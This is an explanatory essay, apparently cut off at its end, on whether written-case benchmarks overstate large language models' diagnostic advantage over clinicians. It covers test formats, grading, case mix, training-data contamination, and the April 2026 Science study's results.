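# Do vignette benchmarks overstate AI's advantage over clinicians in real practice?

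## How AI and clinicians are compared on written cases

A vignette is a written description of a real or invented patient that examiners use to test clinicians. In 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued in *Science* that developers should test diagnostic machines on written cases too, and developers have done so ever since. Today they usually test a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and answers in text, like the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers give the LLM and a group of clinicians the same cases and mark both sets of answers. In many recent studies, the LLM scores much higher than the clinicians.

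Whether an AI that outperforms clinicians on written cases would be as far ahead with real patients is a question of external validity, meaning how far a study's result holds outside its conditions. Even people with an AI product to promote raise this question. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) quotes Dominic King, who heads the health unit at Microsoft AI, on why a perfect score on a multiple-choice test shows little about real practice: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

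### The test formats

The tests differ mainly in how much of a clinician's work somebody has already done before the test-taker sees the case.

In a multiple-choice exam, nearly all the work of gathering information and narrowing the possible answers is already done. Each question describes a patient in a few lines, or asks for a fact, and offers several answers, one of which is marked as correct. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) used three popular collections of these questions, MedQA-USMLE (named after the United States Medical Licensing Examination), MedMCQA and PubMedQA. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes, which helps to explain why the format is so common. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, summarises a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which nearly half used exam-style questions and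 only five per cent used real patient data. She also describes an experiment showing how much the answer options can affect accuracy. Researchers rewrote standard questions so that the correct choice became "none of the other answers", without changing the medical content. Accuracy dropped sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third.

A full vignette has no answer options. The test-taker reads the whole write-up at once, which includes the patient's history and usually the examination and some test results, and answers in free text. The best-known source is the NEJM case records, difficult hospital cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the New England Journal of Medicine publishes as clinicopathological conferences. In these conferences, an expert physician reasons aloud from the history and early results before colleagues reveal the diagnosis. Some vignette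 studies ask for more than a diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had physicians name three candidate diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, commit to one, and propose up to three next steps, with points for every part. Other studies ask what to do for the patient, or how a test result should change the probability of a disease.

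A staged vignette presents the same kind of material in instalments. The cases in NEJM Healer, a teaching collection of virtual patients, go from the first complaint through the patient's other symptoms and the physical examination to the test results, and the test-taker answers again at each step. In a stricter version, the test-taker has to ask for each instalment. In *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), the benchmark on which Microsoft measured its MAI-DxO system, the case opens with a short summary, and a program called the gatekeeper releases further findings only on request. Scores for separate stages can differ from a single final score. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues scored current models on five parts of clinical reasoning. They found the models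 accurate on the final diagnosis but much weaker at listing the possible diagnoses.

Chart review uses the records of real patients. Researchers select past admissions, extract what staff had recorded by a certain point, and ask the AI and the comparison doctors to assess each case. At emergency department triage, the record may contain little more than age, sex, the main complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note. Researchers don't edit the text for the test, but a nurse or doctor has already met the patient and decided what was worth writing down, and the comparison doctors can't examine the patient themselves.

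Simulated consultations come closest to real ones. The clinician or AI talks or types with a standardised patient, a trained actor who presents a scripted illness, and has to ask questions to get the history. Handler mentions 2025 work in which conversational AI did about as well as physicians in simulated primary care. The illness is still scripted, though, and its outcome was chosen in advance.

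### One case from text to score

Case 36-2021 of the NEJM case records concerned an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium usually caught by handling animals, meat or fish. To turn a case like this into a test, researchers keep the opening presentation and remove the expert's discussion, the final diagnosis and any later scans or biopsies that would reveal it. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, used 302 of these records, and the history that remained was typically about a thousand words long. The prompt to the model ended with the question "What are the top 10 most likely diagnoses?" The answer is a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's complaint.

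*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) includes the list of possible diagnoses that OpenAI's o1-preview model produced for case 36-2021. The model ranked anthrax of the skin first, tularaemia (another infection that people catch from animals) second, and erysipeloid (the skin disease that *Erysipelothrix* causes) third, followed by four others. The older GPT-4 listed nine possibilities for the same patient, mostly more common bacterial skin infections, and the right bacterium was not among them.

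To mark the lists, graders need a reference standard, which is the diagnosis or plan that counts as correct and the method used to establish it. For the NEJM case records, the standard is the published diagnosis, which pathology has normally confirmed. Other tests have less certain standards. In the chart review by Brodeur and colleagues, two internists read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, independently wrote down a final diagnosis, and then discussed their disagreements. Treatment questions often have no laboratory result to check answers against, and the standard is a scoring sheet that a panel of experts agreed on.

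Two physicians then graded each list on the Bond scale. A list earns 5 if it includes the exact diagnosis, 4 if it includes something very close, 3 if it includes a related condition that might have led a doctor to the answer, 2 if the related condition would probably not have helped, and 0 if nothing on it is close. On case 36-2021, GPT-4 scored 3 and o1-preview scored 5, even though o1-preview's first diagnosis, anthrax, was wrong. The two physicians gave the same score on 120 of 143 cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement.

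Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is first on the list, and top-*k* accuracy is the share in which it is among the first *k* entries. For example, o1-preview's answer to Case 36-2021 counts as wrong under top-1 but correct under top-3 or top-10. The two measures can differ widely over a whole test. Google's model included the correct diagnosis in its list of ten in 59 per cent of cases and ranked it first in 29 per cent. In *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions*, which used forty case records, the free version of ChatGPT at the time listed the correct diagnosis in 42.5 per cent of cases and picked it as the most likely in 27.5 per cent.

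Comparing top-k scores means little unless every list stops at the same *k*, since a longer list has more chances to include the right diagnosis. When Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, let GPT-3.5 list as many diagnoses as it would, it averaged 30 per case, against about 17 for the hospital's own discussants. Lists can differ in length even under a cap. McDuff and colleagues asked their model for ten diagnoses, while their clinicians could stop at three. The rule for what counts as a match affects scores at least as much. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 was right on 31.7 per cent of 104 cases when the diagnosis itself had to match, and on 71.2 per cent when it only had to fall in the same chapter of the International Classification of Diseases, roughly the right organ system.

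Graders who know that an AI wrote a list of diagnoses may mark it more harshly or more kindly, so careful studies use blinded grading, which hides who wrote each answer. Hiding the author takes some work because LLMs and doctors write differently. In their chart review, Brodeur and colleagues reduced every answer to a ranked list of at most five diagnoses, had a separate language model spell out the abbreviations, and asked an emergency physician to check a hundred of the results against the originals. When the two graders tried to guess who wrote each list, both answered "can't tell" more than four times in five. Blinding is much harder when a team grades only the AI's answers and compares them with doctors' scores from an earlier study, as Brodeur and colleagues did for several of their vignette tests.

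The comparison also depends on the comparator, meaning the clinicians the AI is measured against and the tools and time they were allowed. McDuff and colleagues recruited twenty American internists, who first listed possible diagnoses without help. They then revised their lists, half the time with internet search and the usual reference works and half the time with the option of consulting the LLM itself. The internists' lists included the right diagnosis in 33.6 per cent of cases without help and 44.4 per cent with search. For the same set of model answers, the benchmark gap, which is the AI's score minus the clinicians' score on a test, was therefore 25.5 points against unaided doctors and 14.7 points against doctors using search.

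### Overstatement as arithmetic

The practice gap is the same difference measured in the care of real patients. A benchmark overstates the AI's advantage if the benchmark gap is larger than the practice gap, and the size of the overstatement is one minus the other:

Overstatement = benchmark gap − practice gap

Each gap is itself a subtraction, so the terms can change places without changing the result:

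Overstatement = (AI's fall from test to practice) − (clinicians' fall from test to practice)

A fall here is the test score minus the practice score, so it is negative for anyone who does better in practice. The two examples below are invented, and their scores are percentages of cases handled correctly.

| Invented example | AI: test → practice | Clinicians: test → practice | Benchmark gap | Practice gap | Overstatement |
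|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians improve | 80 → 65 | 40 → 60 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Clinicians get worse | 80 → 70 | 60 → 40 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

In the upper row, the AI scores 15 points lower in practice than on the test and the clinicians score 20 points higher, so the AI's lead shrinks from 40 points to 5. This could happen if the test consisted of rare diseases that doctors had to name from memory, while in the clinic they saw mostly common complaints and could examine the patient or call a colleague. In the lower row, the AI scores 10 points lower in practice, but the clinicians score 20 points lower, perhaps because they are tired and have ten minutes per patient, so the AI's lead grows from 20 points to 30. The test in the lower row therefore understated the AI's advantage, which the AI's scores alone would not reveal.

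Much of the criticism of vignette tests concerns only the AI's score. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the published version of the preprint that contains case 36-2021, concede that clinicians curate and "clean up" the cases in many benchmarks, which may overstate how well AI would do on messy clinical data. Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi (2025), in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, point out that an LLM still depends on someone to supply the relevant history and examination findings. Handler reports that models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or work with incomplete information. These points may all be true, but even if the AI's score falls, its gap with doctors would narrow only if their scores fell by less, and messy data and missing information trouble doctors too.

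Chart review is weaker evidence about real practice than it seems. It gives the AI something close to real data, but the doctors are reading a stranger's notes, which is not how they practise, so their scores don't measure their performance at the bedside. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey made a related point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, saying that the emergency cases in the April 2026 *Science* paper tested second opinions, with no real-time decisions or patient management. Adam Rodman, one of that paper's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the model's diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but that this does not mean deploying it would change patients' care.

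The subtraction also requires the same measure for both gaps. Top-10 accuracy has no natural counterpart in a clinic where most patients never have a biopsy and many recover before anyone settles on a diagnosis. Studies in working clinics therefore tend to measure something else, such as whether a reviewer finds the treatment appropriate, and a gap in that measure cannot simply be subtracted from a benchmark gap in top-10 accuracy. An answer still needs all four quantities in the formula, even where nobody has measured them all.

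### From exam passes to *Science*

By 2023 GPT-4 and Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 scored well on multiple-choice medical exams. Late that year McDuff and colleagues released a comparison of AI and clinicians on NEJM case records, which *Nature* published in April 2025. In October 2024 Goh and colleagues reported a randomised trial on written cases in which the median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4, 74 for physicians without it, and 92 for GPT-4 alone. Two months later Brodeur and colleagues released a preprint with "superhuman" in its title. In June 2025 King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO had solved up to 85 per cent of a set of NEJM case records, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

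Takahashi and colleagues cited a meta-analysis of 83 studies, many of them on older models, in which generative AI averaged 52.1 per cent accuracy and showed no overall advantage over physicians. On 30 April 2026 *Science* published the study by Brodeur and colleagues, which no longer had "superhuman" in its title and included emergency patients' records among its tests. On 22 October 2026 the same journal published Microsoft's study of over 300 unusual cases, in which the AI was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet.

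## Three answers to whether the gap is overstated

Doctors and researchers have drawn three different conclusions from results like these. Some think written cases make the AI look better than it is and put doctors at a disadvantage, so its lead would shrink or disappear with real patients. Others think the lead is real and will grow. Still others say that a score on written cases, however fair, doesn't measure care, and that only trials in working clinics can show whether patients would be better off. Some people, including Adam Rodman and his co-authors on the April 2026 *Science* paper, hold more than one of these positions.

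### Written cases flatter the AI

The harshest criticism comes from Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. They call the comparisons false equivalencies and their conclusions "scientifically invalid", because the studies make doctors compete on the AI's "home turf", which is text. They argue that a doctor starts observing before anyone speaks, noticing how the patient walks in, whether the breathing is laboured, and whether the breath has the fruity smell of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Little of this reaches the notes, which mostly record the clinician's conclusions. They think that working from such notes tests reading comprehension more than diagnosis.

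A vignette might include the words "rigid abdomen". A doctor at the bedside would have felt the rigidity and learned whatever else the examination turned up, so the doctor has less to go on than usual. An LLM can't examine a patient, so the phrase gives it a finding it couldn't have obtained itself. In real practice, the doctor can do the examination, and the LLM doesn't get the finding unless somebody types it in. Both changes narrow the gap, because the doctor's score rises and the LLM's falls.

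Toma and Yusupov want researchers either to state that the doctors are working under a handicap or to give the AI sights and sounds comparable to a doctor's, which they consider infeasible with current systems. But the comparison is still valid despite the handicap, which lowers the doctors' score by an amount we can't determine from their argument. They also suggest that AI does best on textbook presentations and loses its advantage on unusual patients. This is hard to reconcile with the NEJM case records, which are far from textbook presentations and on which AI systems have had some of their largest leads.

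Takahashi and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, which is that LLMs may rank a rare disease that closely matches the symptoms above a common disease that matches only some of them. This would raise their scores on a test full of rare diseases, but in a family doctor's clinic, where most patients have something common, it could lead to needless testing and alarm.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the paper that introduced SDBench, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) make the narrower complaint that "static benchmarks risk overstating model competence". A full vignette can't show whether a model would cling to its first guess, stop looking too early or order every test available. SDBench was meant to fix this, but the researchers acknowledge that it includes no patients who are healthy or have harmless complaints, so they could not count false alarms. They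 also don't know whether their system's gains on hard cases carry over to everyday ones. The doctors they recruited were all generalists, who might normally refer the hard cases to a specialist.

Those doctors also worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. King and Nori defended this as a way "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance". That is reasonable to measure, but doctors treating patients can look things up and phone a colleague. The version that *Science* published in October 2026 allowed textbooks and the internet, which answers part of the objection. It was still a simulation, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) points out.

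Allen Li argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the April *Science* paper's marking scheme for treatment cases rewards length. An answer gains points for each item on the examiners' list and, on most questions, loses none for unnecessary tests, so a model that lists everything can outscore a doctor who names only what the patient needs. Kristen Panthagani points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the paper's emergency comparison included no emergency doctors, only two internists, whose job doesn't include triage.

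### The gap is real and may be larger than it looks

The main reply to the critics is that the AI kept its lead when researchers tested it without edited write-ups. Brodeur and colleagues did this in their chart review of emergency patients. Harvard Medical School's *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks spanning published cases* describes the review as testing what doctors do every day, which is to "review a messy patient chart and decide what to do next". If careful editing had produced the AI's lead on vignettes, the lead should have disappeared here, which is why Rodman told Narang that the result was "not just an artifact" of vignettes.

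The AI's lead was also widest at triage, when the record held the least information. If the AI depended on other clinicians' work in the record, its lead should have grown as that work accumulated, but it shrank. Li interprets the same pattern differently, arguing that no decision in an emergency department depends on the triage list alone, and that the AI's advantage fades as doctors order tests, examine the patient and watch how treatment is working.

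This defence covers only diagnosis from a written record. In the same interview, Rodman said LLMs are very good at combining information a physician has gathered and at taking a history by talking to the patient, but "not at all good" at the rest of the diagnostic process, such as examining the patient, phoning other people and investigating.

Other defenders claim much more. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla reviewed the literature on AI in medicine since January 2024. They concluded that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms licensed physicians" at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing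 chronic disease. They were arguing against the physician Robert Wachter, who expects the best care to come from doctors using AI and has described care from AI alone as medicine's "economy class".

Emanuel and colleagues expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skills they no longer practise. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who does not advocate replacing doctors, told the Science Media Centre that "each generation of frontier models outperforms the last". Journal papers lag behind these improvements. The April 2026 *Science* paper mainly tested models that OpenAI had released in late 2024, so its AI scores were out of date when it appeared and probably lower than newer models would have achieved.

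The trend doesn't settle the dispute, though. Newer models do better on written cases, but the critics question whether that skill carries over to patients. The trend would count against the critics only if newer models also improved at whatever the written cases leave out.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, rejected the essay's conclusion. "Physicians have to be in the loop," he said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Wired, Whyte also objected that some of the studies the essay cites were only simulations and that some contradict its conclusions. Emanuel defended the essay as a prediction of where medicine will be in four years. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but it doesn't answer Whyte's objections to the current evidence.

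The authors concede part of that complaint. Their caveats, listed in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), include that most of the supporting evidence comes from simulated encounters. The article also notes that Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In a passage quoted by epocrates, the authors still call their prediction that AI alone may soon give better care at the five tasks "unsettling" but probable. Prasad, a physician who expected more people to agree, thinks it "absolutely possible" that AI will make many medical decisions better than most doctors. He points out that AI already proves theorems that no human had proved.

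The gap could also be understated because of how doctors work. A doctor answering a written case has only one patient to think about and no others waiting. Health researchers use the term "know-do gap" for the difference between what clinicians say they would do on a vignette and what they do with patients. If that difference is large, vignettes overstate doctors' performance too. Some doctors also have no specialist to call. Nori and colleagues think their results matter most for clinicians in remote and poorly equipped places, where an unaided generalist is closer to what a patient would actually get.

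### Only trials can measure care

People who want trials object that a test of AI against doctors answers a question few clinics face, whether or not the test is biased. In *Benchmark bickering*, Adam Kucharski recalls talking to Megan Stevenson of the University of Virginia, who studied algorithms in the justice system. She told him that human versus machine "is not the interesting or important question", because in practice the choice is usually between a person with the machine and a person without it. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) similarly argued in *AI vs doctors*, after Microsoft's announcement, that the contest is the wrong question for healthcare's future.

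The two comparisons can give very different answers. Toma and Yusupov point out that an AI that is right more often than a doctor can still be wrong about patients the doctor gets right. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, the AI and the doctor both diagnose 50 correctly, only the AI is right about 30, only the doctor is right about 10, and both are wrong about the last 10. The AI scores 80 and the doctor 60, but how much the AI adds to the doctor's work depends on what the doctor does in the 40 cases where exactly one of them is right.

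| When exactly one of them is right, the doctor... | Correct diagnoses out of 100 | Change from the doctor working alone |
|---|---|---|
| always keeps their own answer | 60 | 0 |
| always takes the AI's answer | 80 | +20 |
| always recognises the right answer | 90 | +30 |
| always picks the wrong answer | 50 | −10 |

The numbers are invented, and real doctors would fall somewhere between these extremes. But the same 20-point gap could go with a 30-point gain or a 10-point loss, and the separate scores don't show which to expect.

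A correct diagnosis may also change nothing for the patient. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on the history of hospital quality improvement, which relies on Donabedian's triad. The triad sorts measures into structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals found processes the easiest to count and spent decades improving them, but some turned out to have little to do with patients' health. Most studies in which AI beats doctors measure processes, such as taking a history or naming a disease. Ranji thinks AI researchers risk repeating the hospitals' mistake, and cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the paperwork but not patients' outcomes.

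Several people who built the benchmarks agree that they are no longer enough. In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that the challenge Ledley and Lusted set in 1959 "has now been consistently met", and that researchers should turn to clinical trials. Arjun Manrai, another senior author, made the same point in Lifespan.io's *"Thinking" AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*: "we desperately need rigorous prospective trials", meaning trials that enrol patients first and then follow them. Handler describes a report that Brodeur and Rodman led with Ethan Goh and Jonathan Chen, both of whom have also published benchmark studies. The group warns that AI's impressive results often depend on how narrowly researchers frame the problem, and asks researchers to measure what matters to patients. TUN's *Medical AI Outpaces Safety Checks, Researchers Warn* covers a commentary in *Science*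 by researchers at Flinders University in Australia, who add that safety checks are falling behind the technology.

Trials have weaknesses too. They take years, and the model tested may be obsolete by the time the results appear. Results for one tool in one country's clinics may not apply to another tool elsewhere. Benchmarks are still useful while trials are under way, because a model that can't find the diagnosis in a complete write-up is unlikely to find it in an incomplete one. A good score is therefore some evidence that a model will do well in practice, though far from proof.

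### What nobody disputes

The participants in this debate largely agree on several points. Toma and Yusupov, despite their scorn, accept that LLMs can match or beat physicians at interpreting text. Emanuel and his co-authors limit their claim to cognitive work and leave surgery and childbirth to people. Microsoft's researchers and their critics agree that multiple-choice exams make AI look better than it is. Nearly everyone wants more evidence from real clinics.

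They disagree about what to believe until that evidence arrives. Toma and Yusupov would treat any claim that AI outperforms doctors as "unsubstantiated" until someone shows it under realistic conditions. Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI working alone to be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical tasks by 2030, and want doctors and policymakers to prepare urgently. Part of the dispute is therefore about who has the burden of proof, which no measurement can settle. Evidence could help resolve five other points in the dispute.

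### Five points that evidence could settle

1. Does the AI keep its lead on ordinary patients? The critics would gain support if the lead shrank on patients who had not been selected for difficulty, or if the AI found serious disease in people who didn't have it. A similar lead on a typical week's patients would count against them. Researchers can test part of this without leaving paper, because vignettes don't have to describe rare hospital cases. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on cases from local primary care.

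2. Does it keep its lead when it has to find things out for itself? Emanuel and his co-authors put getting information from patients first on their list of tasks at which AI rivals or beats doctors. If they are right, the AI should do about as well after interviewing a patient as after reading somebody else's notes. If its accuracy falls much further than the doctors' when both start from scratch, the written cases were doing part of its work.

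3. How well do clinicians do under fair conditions? A fair test would use doctors from the right specialty, with their usual tools and colleagues. If their scores came close to the AI's, much of the benchmark gap would turn out to reflect how researchers ran the tests. The gap would look real if the doctors stayed far behind, and understated if they did even worse with patients than on paper.

4. Does a higher score mean better treatment and healthier patients? Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre that producing a good list of diagnoses is "not the same as improving patient care". He would be vindicated if an AI that named more diseases correctly changed few treatments, or changed them without helping anyone. Fewer missed diagnoses followed by fewer deaths or failed treatments would suggest that benchmark scores do track something patients care about.

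5. What happens to the lead when a doctor or patient uses the AI? If doctors with AI do much better than doctors without it, at least some of the AI's advantage is reaching patients. If they do no better, the people who want trials will conclude that the benchmark gap was a poor guide to care. Emanuel and his co-authors would draw another conclusion from the same result. They think doctors often override good advice from a machine, so a disappointing result for the pair could mean that the AI should work alone. A trial that only compares doctors with and without AI can't tell these explanations apart. It would need a third group of patients whom the AI treats by itself, and Emanuel and his co-authors say that rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test that in a working clinic.

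## Which cases go into the test

The New England Journal of Medicine publishes case records that doctors can learn from, which usually means hard cases. Joseph Alderman, an NHS anaesthetist, told the Science Media Centre that the series contains some of the most challenging diagnostic puzzles in medicine. The 2021 and 2022 cases that Brodeur and colleagues reproduce include two diseases that a family doctor could work for decades without diagnosing. One patient had Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver, in which immune cells multiply and damage the organs, and another had a rare form of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle.

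These patients also have a confirmed diagnosis, which researchers need in order to mark answers. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, uses 300 NEJM cases, all "diagnostically resolved". Many hospital patients never get a confirmed diagnosis. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain that led to admission at one Boston hospital. The most common main diagnosis at discharge, at 7.4 per cent, was "chest pain", the symptom the patients arrived with. The fifteen most common diagnoses together covered only a third of the patients.

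Whoever writes a case record already knows the answer, so they can keep the findings that matter and leave out much of the rest. Wu and colleagues point out that real records are harder to work from because information is missing and some of the evidence conflicts.

Editing makes a case easier and rarity makes it harder for doctors and AI alike, so neither automatically favours the AI. But rarity probably hurts doctors more, because they know best the diseases they have treated, while an LLM has read about thousands of diseases that are unlikely to come up in a family doctor's clinic.

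### How case mix changes the lead

Case mix means the proportions of common, rare, mild and severe cases in a test or a clinic. In the following invented example, an AI leads doctors by 47 points on rare cases and by 2 points on routine ones, and 5 per cent of a clinic's patients are rare cases. The overall lead is the average of the two leads, weighted by how many patients of each kind there are:

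Overall lead = (0.05 × 47) + (0.95 × 2) = 2.35 + 1.90 = 4.25 points

A test made up entirely of rare cases would show a 47-point lead for the AI, while its lead in the clinic would be about 4 points. The benchmark gap would be eleven times the practice gap even if the doctors and the AI performed exactly as well in the clinic, case for case, as they did on the test.

| Share of rare cases | Lead on rare cases | Lead on routine cases | Overall lead |
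|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the test) | 47 | not measured | 47 |
| 5% | 47 | 2 | 4.25 |
| 5% | 23.5 | 2 | about 3 |
| 5% | 47 | −3 | −0.5 |

Halving the AI's lead on rare cases reduces its overall lead by only about one point. If the AI is 3 points worse than doctors on routine cases, instead of 2 points better, its overall lead disappears. That lead therefore depends almost entirely on the routine cases, which tests built on the NEJM case records don't contain.

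A small overall lead can still matter. Among 2,000 patients in this clinic, the AI would diagnose 85 more correctly than the doctors would, 47 of them among the 100 with rare diseases. An average weights a missed cancer the same as a missed cold, so if the rare cases are the dangerous ones, the 4-point average lead understates what the AI adds.

### Cases the model may have read before

An LLM's training text may include a published case and its answer, a problem researchers call contamination. This would inflate the AI's score on that case without helping any new patient. Researchers have several ways to look for contamination, but none is conclusive.

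One check for contamination, where test cases appear in a model's training text, is to compare its results on cases from before and after its training cut-off. For o1-preview, the training text ended in October 2023. Brodeur and colleagues found that the model listed the correct diagnosis in 87 of 109 NEJM case records from before that date (79.8 per cent) and 25 of 34 later ones (73.5 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.59). With so few later cases, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points either way, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a fall of 20 points. Gustavo Carneiro told the Science Media Centre that the check makes contamination unlikely, but that only a prospective study could rule it out.

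This check is also getting harder to run, because a newly released model may have very few cases from after its cut-off. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) applied it to 61 NEJM case records, collecting 20 answers per case from each model. The researchers had to leave out any model whose cut-off date they didn't know, and any model for which all the cases fell on one side of that date.

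Unpublished cases avoid the problem of dates. Takahashi and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished vignettes than on published internal medicine cases. That result is a warning, but it comes from an old model, and the newer evidence is more favourable to the AI. The *Science* study included six "landmark" cases from a 1994 evaluation of diagnostic software. Researchers had deliberately kept these cases out of public view. o1-preview's median score on them was 97 per cent, and GPT-4's was 92 per cent in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues.

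Li notes that the AI's lead over doctors on the landmark cases fell just short of statistical significance, and he describes them as the study's only vignettes that had never been released. But *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), which accompanied the first public release of the landmark case data, also describes a first release of the Grey Matters cases, five vignettes about managing a patient's treatment. The AI had one of its largest leads on those. Because both sets were released in September 2026, neither can serve as unseen test cases for models trained from now on. The study's emergency department records remain private.

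*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, deliberately contaminated two models to see how their scores would change. It had released 30 per cent of its cases and kept 70 per cent private. One model received the released cases and the experts' recommendations in its prompt, and another, much smaller model was trained on them directly. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly lower on the private ones. Such a gap is therefore a sign of contamination, at least when the contamination is this crude.

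Real hospital records can also end up in training data. Takahashi and colleagues list MIMIC, a widely shared collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, among the material developers have used to train LLMs. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark built on MIMIC, checked for memorisation by cutting radiology reports in half and asking models to continue them. It compared each continuation with the real ending and with a random report, since radiologists reuse many phrases. The open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, showed no sign of recall. For the proprietary models, a matching run of twelve tokens (words or pieces of words) could have come from memory or standard phrasing, so the paper could not rule out earlier exposure. However, models did very badly at diagnoses the record doesn't state, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

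Altering the answer options, as in the "none of the other answers" experiment that Handler describes, tests whether a model relies on familiar patterns. A model whose score drops by a third after the change was relying on them, whether or not it had seen that exact question. The altered question may also be harder for people. The check works only on multiple-choice exams, so it can't be used on the NEJM case records, which have no answer options.

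Exposure could therefore be adding some points to the AI's scores on published cases, but it explains little of the lead. On the 34 later cases, o1-preview still listed the right diagnosis 73.5 per cent of the time. The internists tested by McDuff and colleagues, who worked on other case records and gave shorter lists, did so 44.4 per cent of the time with the help of search.

### The April 2026 *Science* study

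Brodeur and colleagues ran five experiments on vignettes with o1-preview, mostly taking the clinicians' scores from earlier studies.

| Experiment | Cases | o1-preview | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on NEJM case records | 143 | Correct diagnosis on the list in 78.3%, in first place in 52% | Lower on the 101 cases that an earlier study had given to doctors |
| Written reasoning on NEJM Healer cases | 20, each in four stages | Perfect score on 78 of 80 answers | Perfect score on 28 of 80 for senior doctors, 16 of 72 for doctors in training |
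| Treatment decisions on Grey Matters cases | 5 | Median 89% | Median 34% with the usual reference works, 41% with GPT-4 |
| Diagnostic reasoning on landmark cases | 6 | Median 97% | Median 74% with the usual reference works, 76% with GPT-4 |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5, on primary care topics | Slightly better than GPT-4 | 553 clinicians, whose estimates varied much more widely |

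o1-preview also did well on the NEJM cases by other measures. It chose the correct next test in 87.5 per cent of the cases the researchers could mark, and an unhelpful one in 1.5 per cent. It gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6 per cent of the 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted, compared with 72.9 per cent for GPT-4.

The abstract reports that the LLM outperformed physicians in all experiments, but some of the leads are uncertain. After adjusting for differences between cases and participants, the researchers found a lead over doctors using reference works of 48 points on the Grey Matters cases, with a 95 per cent interval from 38 to 59. On the landmark cases the lead was 20 points, with an interval that just included zero. On the Healer cases, the researchers also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, dangerous conditions a doctor has to consider at the start. The model listed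 a median of 92 per cent of them, not significantly more than the doctors did. For someone arriving at an emergency department, identifying these conditions may matter more than the quality of the written reasoning.

The sixth experiment used real patients, drawn at random from people who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period. The final analysis included 76 cases. The researchers copied text from each patient's record at three stages, without cleaning it up, and gave the same text to the o1 model and to two senior internists. The scores below are the percentages of patients for whom the list of up to five diagnoses contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

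| Stage | What the record added | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Main complaint, vital signs, nurse's note, presumptive diagnosis | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | History, examination, the doctor's reasoning, scan reports, laboratory results | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | The admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

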